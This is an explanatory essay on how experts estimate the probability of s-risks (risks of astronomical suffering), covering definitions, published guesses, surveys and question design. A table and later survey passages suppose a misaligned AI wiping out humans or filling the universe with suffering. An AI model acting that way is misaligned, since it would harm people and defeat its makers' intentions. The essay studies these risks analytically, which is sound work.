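# Estimating the probability of s-risks: how expert judgments are elicited, checked and reported when the harm is very large

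## What s-risks are and why their probability must be judged

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has existed on Earth so far. The concept belongs to the study of humanity's long-term future, and it is the main subject of two research groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. An actuary can calculate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but as far as anyone knows, no event of this kind has ever happened, so estimating its probability requires judgment.

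The working definition of an s-risk, from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), is the risk of an event that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". An amount is significant if it is large compared with the suffering we should expect in the future anyway, counting only suffering that people's actions can affect. Some authors compare it only with past suffering on Earth, and this difference matters when wording a survey question.

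S-risks vary in scale and severity. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, asks the reader to imagine a world that contains only torment and cruelty, then points out that a world with somewhat fewer victims, or somewhat milder suffering, would still count. A probability for "an s-risk" therefore covers a range of outcomes, and the worst of them can be much less likely than the range as a whole. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that writers also use the term loosely, sometimes for the chance of the event and sometimes for the event itself. In both cases, the probability being judged is that of the event.

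### Three kinds of s-risk

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possible scenarios by how the suffering comes about.

An incidental s-risk is one that arises as a side effect when somebody pursues another goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of trillions of digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience) that perform computational labour under terrible conditions. This could happen without anyone wanting the minds to suffer, if their owners don't care or would prefer a painless alternative but won't pay for it.

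In an agential s-risk, someone causes the harm on purpose. A dictator who enjoys cruelty might gain secure control of very advanced technology and use it to hurt enormous numbers of victims for as long as the regime lasts.

A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Animals in the wild go hungry, fall ill and get eaten, and if such life were common on many planets, the total suffering would be astronomical. If humans carried wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental.

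Baumann calls such examples informed guesses. Together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, and the rest might be scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, much as scholars in the Middle Ages could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. The probability that at least one scenario on a list comes true is therefore only a lower bound on the probability of an s-risk.

### S-risks and existential risks

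An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002. Far more people have estimated the probability of existential risks than of s-risks, so the relationship between the two matters.

In *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers, Daniel (2017) compares risks by their scope, the number of individuals affected, and their severity, how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash has high severity but very small scope. Extinction affects all future human generations and removes everything that would have been valuable in their lives. An s-risk can affect sentient life anywhere, not only humans, and it adds a great deal that is bad as well as removing what is good. On this view, s-risks are the worst existential risks.

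Extinction and astronomical suffering can occur together or separately. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on a discussion forum, illustrates the combinations with a misaligned AI, meaning an AI with goals that its makers did not intend:

| | Humans go extinct | Humans do not go extinct |
|---|---|---|
| **Astronomical suffering** | The AI wipes out humans, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
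| **No astronomical suffering** | The AI wipes out humans | The AI keeps humans as "pets" and limits their growth |

All four outcomes are existential catastrophes, including the two without extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives another case without extinction, in which an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world and most people who live after that have bad lives.

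There are also s-risks that are not existential risks. In the Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy in this future, and humanity may well have achieved everything it could have hoped for. Yet 10^25 is more than a million billion times the number of people now alive. Daniel gives a more balanced example, a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Whether that is also an existential catastrophe depends on one's ethics. A person who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering can regard it as humanity's potential fulfilled, while someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering will regard it as a disaster. Knutsson counts such mixed outcomes as s-risks on either view, provided they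 contain vast severe suffering.

So neither category contains the other, and an estimate of existential risk is not an upper limit on the probability of an s-risk. If a forecaster gives a 10% probability to existential catastrophe this century, that figure includes extinction, which need not involve astronomical suffering, and excludes flourishing futures with a large unhappy minority. Subtracting the probability of extinction from 100% does not give the probability that things go well either.

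### Credence and frequency

People use the word "probability" to mean either an observed frequency or a degree of belief. On the frequency interpretation, the probability of an outcome is how often it occurs within a reference class, a set of cases treated as similar enough to supply a probability. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* gives the example of a die rolled many times, which lands on two in about one roll out of six. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability. Someone can have a credence of 30% that a particular bridge will close for repairs next year, even though next year will come only once.

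Where good frequencies exist, a sensible person's credence follows them, and the distinction hardly matters. Without them, a credence has to rest on arguments. In the digital labourers example, it depends on whether a computer can suffer, whether anyone will build such minds in huge numbers, and whether minds can feasibly be designed to do the same work with little or no suffering. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) says that if painless design turns out to be very easy, an s-risk from this cause is unlikely by default, but that nobody yet knows whether it will be. Two well-informed people can therefore reach very different credences even if neither has made a counting error.

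No s-risk has come true in recorded history, but this doesn't establish a frequency of zero, because a frequency also requires a count of the occasions on which the event could have happened. Daniel names artificial sentience and superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) as the technologies most likely to make s-risks possible, and settlement of space would supply much of the scale. No past century had these things to anything like the required degree, so past centuries don't count as occasions on which s-risks that depend on them could have happened. Natural s-risks need no technology, but the relevant cases are other planets, and nobody has yet observed life on any of them.

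Without a record of past cases, estimators also can't practise by checking their forecasts against outcomes, as weather forecasters do every day. Baumann lists the lack of clear feedback loops and of any comparable historical precedent among the main obstacles to studying s-risks. The resulting estimates could be too low or too high. Daniel argues that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they recall an example, and so underestimate events that have no example to recall. Baumann worries that a scenario described at length starts to seem more representative than it is.

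### The nearest precedent

Factory farming is the precedent cited most often in this literature. DiGiovanni describes its rise as a single development that plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year. Baumann (2017) calls factory farming structurally similar to an incidental s-risk because it came from technology and economic incentives combined with indifference, and hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer.

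It is still not an s-risk that came true, because Baumann's later typology requires suffering to exceed current suffering by several factors of ten. A thousandfold increase on the 2020 figure, for example, would be 70 trillion animals a year.

Factory farming is good evidence that an economy can produce suffering on a huge scale without malice, so estimators need not treat that mechanism as pure speculation. But it is close to useless for estimating a rate, because it is only one case, it is too small to qualify as an s-risk, and there is no agreed set of comparable developments to use as the denominator.

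### Calibration, expected value and orders of magnitude

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 200 events, about 20 of them occur. Because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, an observer cannot tell whether a single s-risk estimate, taken alone, is well or badly calibrated.

Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A ticket that has a 1% chance of paying $500 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $5.

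An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 are three orders of magnitude apart.

We need a probability for s-risks to calculate expected value. Safety engineers define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, a definition that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts from an international standard. Baumann similarly measures the seriousness of an s-risk by multiplying its scope by its probability. Daniel rejects one argument for prioritizing s-risks partly because it leaves out their probability. The argument is that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, and s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. If their probability were zero, working on s-risks would make no sense, however terrible they would be. Baumann's case for taking them seriously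 depends on the claim that their probability is not negligible.

"Not negligible" could describe a wide range of probabilities, and so could these authors' comparisons with extinction. Daniel argues that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. These statements may not conflict, since they are about different sets of outcomes. For either statement, two readers could come up with probabilities that differ by several orders of magnitude.

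### A factor of a thousand

Suppose one expert puts the probability of an s-risk this century at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. If the century passes without one, we learn almost nothing about which expert to believe, because the first gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second 99.9999%. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right would end with 49.975% on the first expert and 50.025% on the second.

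A larger set of similar forecasts would help, but none exists for s-risks. Even if an expert's estimate of 1 in 1,000 were exactly right, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing no events in 1,000 independent cases. It would take about 3,000 cases for that chance to fall to about 5%, low enough for the absence of events to be surprising.

If an s-risk would harm 10^15 beings, each about as badly as a factory-farmed animal, the first expert's probability of 1 in 1,000 gives an expected 10^12 victims, roughly fourteen times the 70 billion land animals killed for meat in a year. The second expert's probability of 1 in 1,000,000 gives 10^9, about a seventieth of the number killed for meat. Someone who ranks problems by expected harm would put the s-risk far ahead of a year of meat production if they trusted the first expert and far behind it if they trusted the second, and no observation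 that anyone is likely to make would show which ranking was right.

If an event would involve 10^25 unhappy beings, as in Althaus and Gloor's example, even a one-in-a-trillion probability gives 10^13 expected victims, more than either expert's figure gives for the smaller event. Greaves argues similarly that the stakes of existential catastrophes in general are so large that even a tiny reduction in their probability could plausibly have very high expected value. Decision theorists disagree about whether such tiny probabilities should carry that much weight.

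## Which estimates have been published

Hardly anyone has published a probability for an s-risk, and no one appears to have surveyed a group of experts to get one. Participants in the large forecasting efforts, such as a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, estimated the probabilities of extinction and other catastrophes instead.

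The published estimates consist of an isolated direct guess, several comparisons of s-risks with extinction, a larger number of judgments about whether the future will be good or bad overall, and estimates of individual factors, such as the chance that digital minds will ever exist. Only the direct guess gives a probability of an s-risk. An estimator could use the rest as evidence, but some of it is much less directly related to that probability than it appears.

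### Aird's database

In Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates* (April 2020), Michael Aird announced a public collection of every quantitative estimate he could find of existential risks "or similarly extreme outcomes". A probability for an s-risk would clearly belong in it. The copy last updated on 20 May 2020 (Aird 2020) has separate sheets for unconditional estimates, conditional estimates, and outcomes short of existential catastrophe, but none contains an s-risk entry.

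A few entries might include astronomical suffering without separating it from other bad outcomes. In a 2017 survey, AI experts gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, with extinction as the example. In a 2016 survey, the mean for a similar outcome was 18%, assuming that human-level AI will exist at some point. Respondents who feared a future full of tormented digital minds would have counted it in their answers to either survey, but nobody can now distinguish them from respondents who thought only of extinction. The database also records that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong considered "Future Bad Global Governance" in a 2015 report on global risks. They thought it impossible to quantify the chance that bad governance would reach their worst category of impact. That category covers a collapse of civilization without recovery or the end of all human life,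 and its definition doesn't include suffering.

The database includes a forecast from Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. In July 2019, its users gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8% that no humans would be alive in 2100. The database lists no such question about astronomical suffering.

A later export of the database adds some judgments about suffering in space and about lasting tyranny, but still gives no probability for an s-risk. It also wrongly records one person's range of 33–50% as a probability of 41.5, which is impossible, and an estimate of about 10% as 0.01. Errors like these are a reason to check any figure from such a compilation against the original.

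Aird didn't want readers to put much trust in the numbers. Many are quick guesses, and it is often unclear what the estimator was estimating. People who publish such estimates also tend to be unusually worried about the risks, and many had seen each other's figures. The database includes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of 10% for the value lost through a failure to align AI. He warned that "if you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

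Convergence Analysis also hosted a blank version of the spreadsheet so that people could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. Aird worried that, with so few estimates available, readers would anchor on the ones they already knew. Anchoring is a greater concern for s-risks, because readers would have almost no other estimates to compare with the first one to become well known.

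### A direct guess

Jens Aslaug divided the long-run future into three scenarios and gave a probability of about 5% to "s-risk like scenarios". The estimate appears in *Jens Aslaug's Quick takes*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good.

Aslaug needed a weight for each scenario to work out whether the future would be good or bad on balance. The argument for the weights is mostly about the other two scenarios. Aslaug argued that the public cares about conserving nature and shows no interest in mass-producing happiness, and so expected people to keep the Earth habitable, and wild animals to go on suffering, for a very long time. Aslaug concluded that the future is more likely than not to be net negative, but that its expected value is positive.

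The 5% is weak evidence about s-risks. It is one person's guess, made in passing, and "s-risk like" does not specify how much suffering qualifies. It mainly shows that somebody who thinks about the subject can arrive at a figure of several percent.

Organisations that work on s-risks have been more reluctant to publish estimates. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues only that the probability is not low enough to ignore, "even if it is low", partly because catastrophic suffering could arise in many independent ways.

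### Comparisons with extinction

Several people have compared the likelihood of s-risks with that of extinction or existential risk instead of giving a probability. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2022) makes such a comparison in its profile *S-risks*, after stating that "we don't know how likely s-risks are". A commenter in an online thread about s-risks guessed that they were about 100 times less probable than existential risks. In another online thread, about "AI hell", the writer listed reasons that people give for not working on s-risks, including that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction. The writer did not name the people who hold this view or explain why they hold it.

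| Who | What they judged | Compared with | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel (2017) | S-risks | Extinction caused by AI | "Not much more unlikely" |
| 80,000 Hours (2022) | Outcomes worse than extinction | Human extinction | "Much lower" |
| DiGiovanni (2023) | The worst s-risks | Human extinction | "Much less likely" |
| Forum commenter | S-risks | Existential risks | About 100 times lower |
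| Unnamed people, according to a forum writer | S-risks | Extinction | A tenth |

These estimates are all intuitions or conclusions of arguments, not results from a survey or a model. The two numerical estimates come with the least explanation.

80,000 Hours says that the probability of s-risks depends largely on how they are defined, and in effect gives two estimates. It considers some future suffering very likely, potentially on a scale far beyond anything on Earth so far, since there may be a great many individuals living all sorts of lives. But people who talk about s-risks often mean outcomes so bad that extinction would be better, and 80,000 Hours guesses that the probability of those is "very low". That guess doesn't apply to s-risks in general, which can also occur in mostly happy futures.

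Converting a ratio into a probability of s-risk also requires an estimate of existential risk. For existential catastrophe caused by AI, the estimates in Aird's database range from 0.05% (James Fodor, over the next 100 years) to 50% (Buck Shlegeris). Dividing these by the forum commenter's factor of 100 gives an s-risk probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 200, a thousandfold range even if everyone accepts the same factor.

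### Judgments about space colonization

More people have been willing to say whether the future will be good or bad. The essayist Brian Tomasik lists beliefs with their probabilities on the website Reducing Suffering, and he gives 72% to the claim that human-inspired colonization of space, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. He makes the same judgment in words in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), even for a future in which human values shape the colonization.

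In *My beliefs*, Stafforini went through the same list and came to very different conclusions. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) lists Tomasik's answer to the colonization item as 72%, Stafforini's as 1% and Dickens's as 40%.

This looks like an enormous disagreement, but much of it came from the wording. The item originally said that colonization would "cause net suffering". Tomasik, who gives most of his moral weight to preventing extreme suffering, meant that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevented. Stafforini and Dickens took it to mean more suffering than happiness. When the three compared notes under Dickens's essay, Tomasik said that on their reading he might go slightly below 50%. Stafforini, for his part, had already given 99% to a version closer to what Tomasik meant, that there would be more suffering than before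 colonization. Sorted by meaning, the answers look like this:

| | Tomasik | Stafforini | Dickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| If colonization happens, it increases suffering | 72% | 99% | No answer |
| If colonization happens, it brings more suffering than happiness | Slightly under 50% | 1% | 40% |
| Earth-originating intelligence colonizes the whole galaxy | 50% | 10% | 20% |

A reader could get a rough s-risk probability by multiplying the probability that a civilization spreads across the galaxy by the probability that it would then increase suffering, since any increase on that scale would probably be astronomical. The product is 36% for Tomasik and about 10% for Stafforini, which is not a large gap in this field. If the second probability is instead that the civilization would contain more suffering than happiness, the product is a little under 25% for Tomasik, 8% for Dickens and 0.1% for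 Stafforini. Changing the definition therefore lowers Stafforini's figure by a factor of about a hundred and Tomasik's by less than two.

None of the three published these products, and they are rough at best. The first two rows are about colonization of any extent and the third is about colonizing the entire galaxy, so the conditions don't quite match. The inputs are also shaky. Tomasik describes most of the numbers on his list as "quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions". Dickens wrote in 2020 that he no longer entirely agreed with his answers from three years earlier. In the discussion under the essay, Stafforini disowned both the 1% and the 99% and said he would put very little weight on any of his answers.

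### Disappointing futures

Dickens had a different worry, that civilization might survive for a very long time without ever becoming especially good. He thought at the time that the three sets of answers were the only public predictions on the subject, so he collected more by polling a Facebook group for effective altruists, where twelve people replied.

Respondents to the poll gave a mean probability of 19% (median 8%) that humanity achieves its long-term potential. They gave a mean probability of 39% (median 40%) that civilization lasts and avoids dystopia but never achieves its potential. The two means leave 42%, which Dickens interprets as the probability of existential catastrophe. That 42% includes extinction, dystopia and any s-risk that ruins the future as a whole, but the poll doesn't show how respondents would have divided it. The 19% might also include some s-risks, if they occurred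 in a civilization that otherwise flourished.

On every question, answers ranged from 0.1% or less to 90% or more. With twelve respondents and answers this far apart, the mean depends heavily on who happened to see the poll.

One of Dickens's own estimates comes closer to s-risks than most. He gave a probability of 1 in 3 to a civilization that "lasts a long time, but is net negative or only weakly net positive". This combines two very different futures, since a net negative civilization could be a catastrophe of suffering, while a weakly net positive one could be something like the present day continued for a million years. Dickens also deliberately let his probabilities add up to slightly more than 100% so that nobody would take them as precise.

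### Bensinger's survey of AI safety researchers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as too little technical safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

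The median answer was 20% for too little research (mean about 30%) and 30% for AI systems that don't do what people intended (mean about 40%).

These high estimates measure lost value, and the future can lose nearly all its value without anyone suffering. One respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, expected instant death followed by "empty optimizers producing paperclips". That future would have no value, but it would also contain no suffering unless the machines themselves can suffer. Conversely, an s-risk in an otherwise excellent future might reduce its overall value only slightly.

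One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, complained that the phrase could mean a great future that might have been greater still, a destroyed world, or a future with "very negative utility". This respondent tried to give a compromise between these readings, and would have given a lower figure for the bad outcomes alone. Another, who answered 10% and 5%, wrote that failures of coordination could plausibly cause "astronomical disvalue relative to coordination successes". This comes closer to describing s-risks than any other published comment, but "relative to" makes it ambiguous, because a future could be astronomically worse than a wonderful one without containing much suffering.

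The results also depended on who answered. Five of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, and their mean for the second question was 80%. The mean for those who named another employer was about 28%. Bensinger warned that respondents might have known that he considered the risk high. Another survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents, found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. Its organisers had invited staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the question did not distinguish between kinds of existential catastrophe.

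Even if researchers agreed on the probability of losing control of AI, they would still need to judge whether losing control makes astronomical suffering more likely. The few published opinions on this are tentative. Tomasik gives a 52% probability that AI under human control would lead to less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AI. Stafforini thinks that uncontrolled AI would probably result in no suffering at all. If he is right, most of the danger that Bensinger's respondents had in mind is not an s-risk.

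### Caviola and Saad's survey on digital minds

The most careful survey in this area, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), collected forecasts about digital minds from 67 people in February and March 2025. They were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey covered only digital minds that originate from our own civilization and have a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

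In one question, respondents rated the expected net welfare of all the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). They were told to assume that the first would be an AI system built with machine learning, created in or before 2040. The 52 responses had a median of 5, a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The group leaned slightly towards a positive outcome, but answers were well spread out on both sides of neutral, and 20% of respondents expected a net negative.

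The 20% in that last figure is a share of respondents, about ten people, so it doesn't mean that experts see a 20% chance that digital minds will suffer. Someone who felt certain that digital minds would have slightly unpleasant lives would be one of the ten, even if they considered astronomical suffering impossible. Someone else might expect mostly happy digital minds and choose 5, and the scale would not record their worry about a 10% chance of horrific suffering.

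The question was also about net welfare, so happiness offsets suffering. A respondent who expected a mixed outcome like Daniel's, with one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, could reasonably choose a positive number.

"Strongly negative" does not specify an amount of suffering, and ten years after the first digital mind is early to look for an s-risk. The median respondent expected digital minds to reach the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and the survey's results suggest billions within a decade, which is comparable to the number of people alive today. By Baumann's threshold, a disaster for every digital mind existing at the ten-year mark could still be too small to count as an s-risk. The question also would not cover an s-risk that took a century to develop.

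The answers show that people who know the subject disagree about whether digital minds will mostly suffer. An estimator who assumes that they will, or that they won't, can't claim that expert opinion has settled the question.

### Estimates of one ingredient

The rest of the survey is more useful to somebody who wants to build an estimate out of parts. The median probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, and the median probability that someone will create them at some point was 73%. By date, the medians were:

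| Digital minds exist by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

A respondent who gives a 65% probability to digital minds by 2100 can't consistently give more than 65% to such minds suffering on an astronomical scale by then. The survey doesn't show how much lower the second probability should be. The definition also leaves out minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, so enormous numbers of simpler minds could suffer without counting towards the 65%.

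Some of the other answers bear on how an s-risk might arise. Respondents' median estimate of the proportion of digital minds that humans would create intentionally was 37%, but few held a view near the middle. One large group expected almost none to be intentional, another expected most or all to be, and a smaller group estimated about 50%. If most digital minds arise by accident, their makers may not know that there is anyone to protect, and an incidental s-risk could begin that way. Respondents also expected the public to significantly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare.

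Respondents most often answered that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute nothing to total welfare in the first ten years. The median answer was 7.5% of total welfare, and a minority gave much higher figures. Those answers matter for the size of the harm because a small number of such minds could account for most of the suffering in the world.

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. A larger survey by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues gives some support to the smaller survey's dates. In both surveys, the median year for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience was 2050, and in the larger one this was true of both AI researchers and a sample of the American public. The larger survey doesn't provide a similar check on the net welfare answers. Caviola and Saad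 emphasize respondents' written reasons more than their numbers.

For agential s-risks, the relevant factor is a regime that nobody can remove. The economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease during that time, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. If genetic screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate, his estimate is 10% under extensive government regulation and 3% if parents remain free to choose.

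Like most of the figures above, Caplan's estimate is one person's judgment, but it is unusually informative because a reader who disagrees can see where. Someone who expects a world state can start from 25% instead of 5%. The estimate is still only one input to the probability of an s-risk, because s-risk researchers, as 80,000 Hours notes, are often concerned with outcomes even worse than a permanent dictatorship, such as a dictatorship that goes on to settle space. To get from Caplan's 5% to the probability of an s-risk, an estimator would need the probability that the regime acquires the technology to cause suffering on that scale and the probability that it then does so, and nobody seems to have published either.

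## Writing the question and the answer scale

Ten experts asked "What is the probability of an s-risk?" may have ten different events in mind. Even experts who agree on the event can give very different numbers depending on whether they answer with a percentage or in the form "1 in X". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats writing the questions and choosing the elicitation tools as separate challenges. Most of the evidence on both comes from forecasts of extinction and other catastrophes, so applying it to s-risks assumes that people make similar mistakes when they estimate s-risks.

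### How much suffering counts

The absolute definition of an s-risk compares an event with past suffering on Earth, while Althaus and Gloor's relative definition compares it with expected future suffering. An event can meet either definition without meeting the other. In the table, one unit stands for all the suffering on Earth to date.

| Future | Suffering expected anyway | Suffering the event adds | S-risk on the absolute definition? | S-risk on the relative definition? |
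|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans take wildlife to thousands of planets, and a dictator seizes one of them | 100,000 units | 100 units | Yes | No |
| Humans stay on Earth and end nearly all suffering there, then a cruel regime takes over | 0.001 units | 0.1 units | No | Yes |

The dictator adds 0.1% to the suffering that would have happened anyway, while the cruel regime causes 100 times as much suffering as expected. Neither event qualifies if an s-risk must pass both tests, as some writers require.

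The relative definition suits people choosing what to work on, because it leaves out harms that are small compared with everything else in the future. It works badly in a survey, because respondents would compare the same event with different amounts of expected suffering. Suppose a pessimist gives a 10% probability to a catastrophe of a million units of suffering. That alone adds 100,000 units to the suffering the pessimist expects, so an event of 1,000 units looks insignificant. An optimist who considers the catastrophe almost impossible would count the same event as an s-risk.

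The absolute definition sets the same threshold for everyone in principle, but nobody has measured how much suffering there has been on Earth. A respondent who thinks insects can suffer has to include hundreds of millions of years of insect life, which makes the threshold far higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses a much lower threshold, all suffering in human history. Only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived, so a respondent who gives animal suffering much weight might conclude that factory farming has already caused more suffering than all of them experienced. Stating an amount of suffering in the question is safer than asking respondents to estimate a historical total.

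### Other choices that change the answer

Respondents need to know whether happiness offsets suffering, as it did on Caviola and Saad's seven-point scale. Total suffering, without subtracting happiness, is the better measure for an s-risk question because s-risks are defined in terms of it.

The time horizon matters at least as much. After running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical of it. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The concerned group gave a 25% probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. For a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the two groups gave 40%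 and 30%. Karger concluded that much of the disagreement was about timing. But the broader set also included a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, so the longer horizon may not fully explain why the estimates were closer.

An s-risk that depends on settling space could easily take longer than a century. A forecaster who gives a tiny probability by 2100 might give a much larger one by 3000, and a question without a date would cover both, along with every later year. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked some respondents for a probability for a fixed year and others for a year for a fixed probability. Fixing the year is more practical for s-risks, because somebody who thinks an s-risk will probably never happen can't name the year in which its probability reaches 50%.

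An s-risk question about digital minds should depend on whether they can suffer, rather than on whether they are conscious. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) sorts possible futures by whether AI is conscious and whether society believes that it is. It rates the risk of AI suffering as highest if AI is conscious and society fails to recognise it. It rates the risk as low if AI is not conscious, but doesn't rule it out, because suffering might not require consciousness.

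If D is the claim that digital minds can suffer and S is the occurrence of an s-risk, then:

P(S) = P(D) × P(S given D) + P(not D) × P(S given not D)

The second product covers s-risks that involve only animals or people. If it is zero, a respondent who gives 90% to D and 1% to S given D has a total of 0.9%, and so does one who gives 9% to D and 10% to S given D. But if scientists proved that digital minds can suffer, the first would move to 1% and the second to 10%. Asking for the parts separately reveals this disagreement.

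Finally, respondents need to know whether to assume that people will try to prevent the harm. Someone might give 5% to an s-risk if nobody tries to prevent it and 0.5% once they account for possible laws against cruelty to digital minds. The 0.5% is a forecast of what will happen, but the 5% is more useful for deciding whether the laws are needed. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, recommend asking how likely an event is under each of several policies, so that policymakers can compare them.

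### From one event to a ladder of severity

A yes-or-no question doesn't distinguish an event just above the threshold from one a billion times worse, however carefully the asker sets the threshold. A severity ladder separates them by assigning a probability to each of a series of levels of harm.

The best recent model is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds, and 214 completed all three. They rated 24 risks, including false information, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between developers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

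For each risk, experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the wording. Experts were to assume business as usual and judge "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
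| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Experts gave their estimates again, assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The mean probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with these efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the efforts short to avoid anchoring experts to a specific budget, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. An s-risk survey could use the same two scenarios, but its organisers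 would have to decide whether more detail is worth the risk of anchoring.

Even the top level starts far below an s-risk. It begins at a million deaths, while factory farming, which is too small to count as an s-risk, kills 70 billion land animals each year. The level has no upper limit, so an expert who feared astronomical suffering would have had to put points for it in the same level as points for a $100 billion loss. Five years is also very little time for an s-risk to develop.

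The larger obstacle is that none of the ten kinds of harm included harm to animals or AI systems. The welfare of AI systems was one of the 24 risks, and experts were asked to rate it using the column for human and civil rights, adjusting it where appropriate. They found this difficult, and some wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the results for this risk out of their main figures and warned readers not to interpret the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. Adding a sixth level to the scale would not be enough to make this an s-risk question, because the levels need a unit of suffering that applies to every kind of being.

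The probability people give to the top level of a scale depends partly on where that level starts. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The participants also differed, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the word "catastrophic" would think the two groups had judged the same thing.

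The number of levels can also affect answers. Researchers asked people how likely they were to rank first in a random group of four. The average answer was 38% when the only options were "first" and "not first", but about 25% when people assigned a probability to each of the four ranks. In both cases, respondents seem to have started from an even split across the options and adjusted from there. An even split over the five Delphi levels puts 20% on catastrophe, which may have raised the answers for the less dangerous risks. An s-risk scale with several astronomical levels would make this problem much worse.

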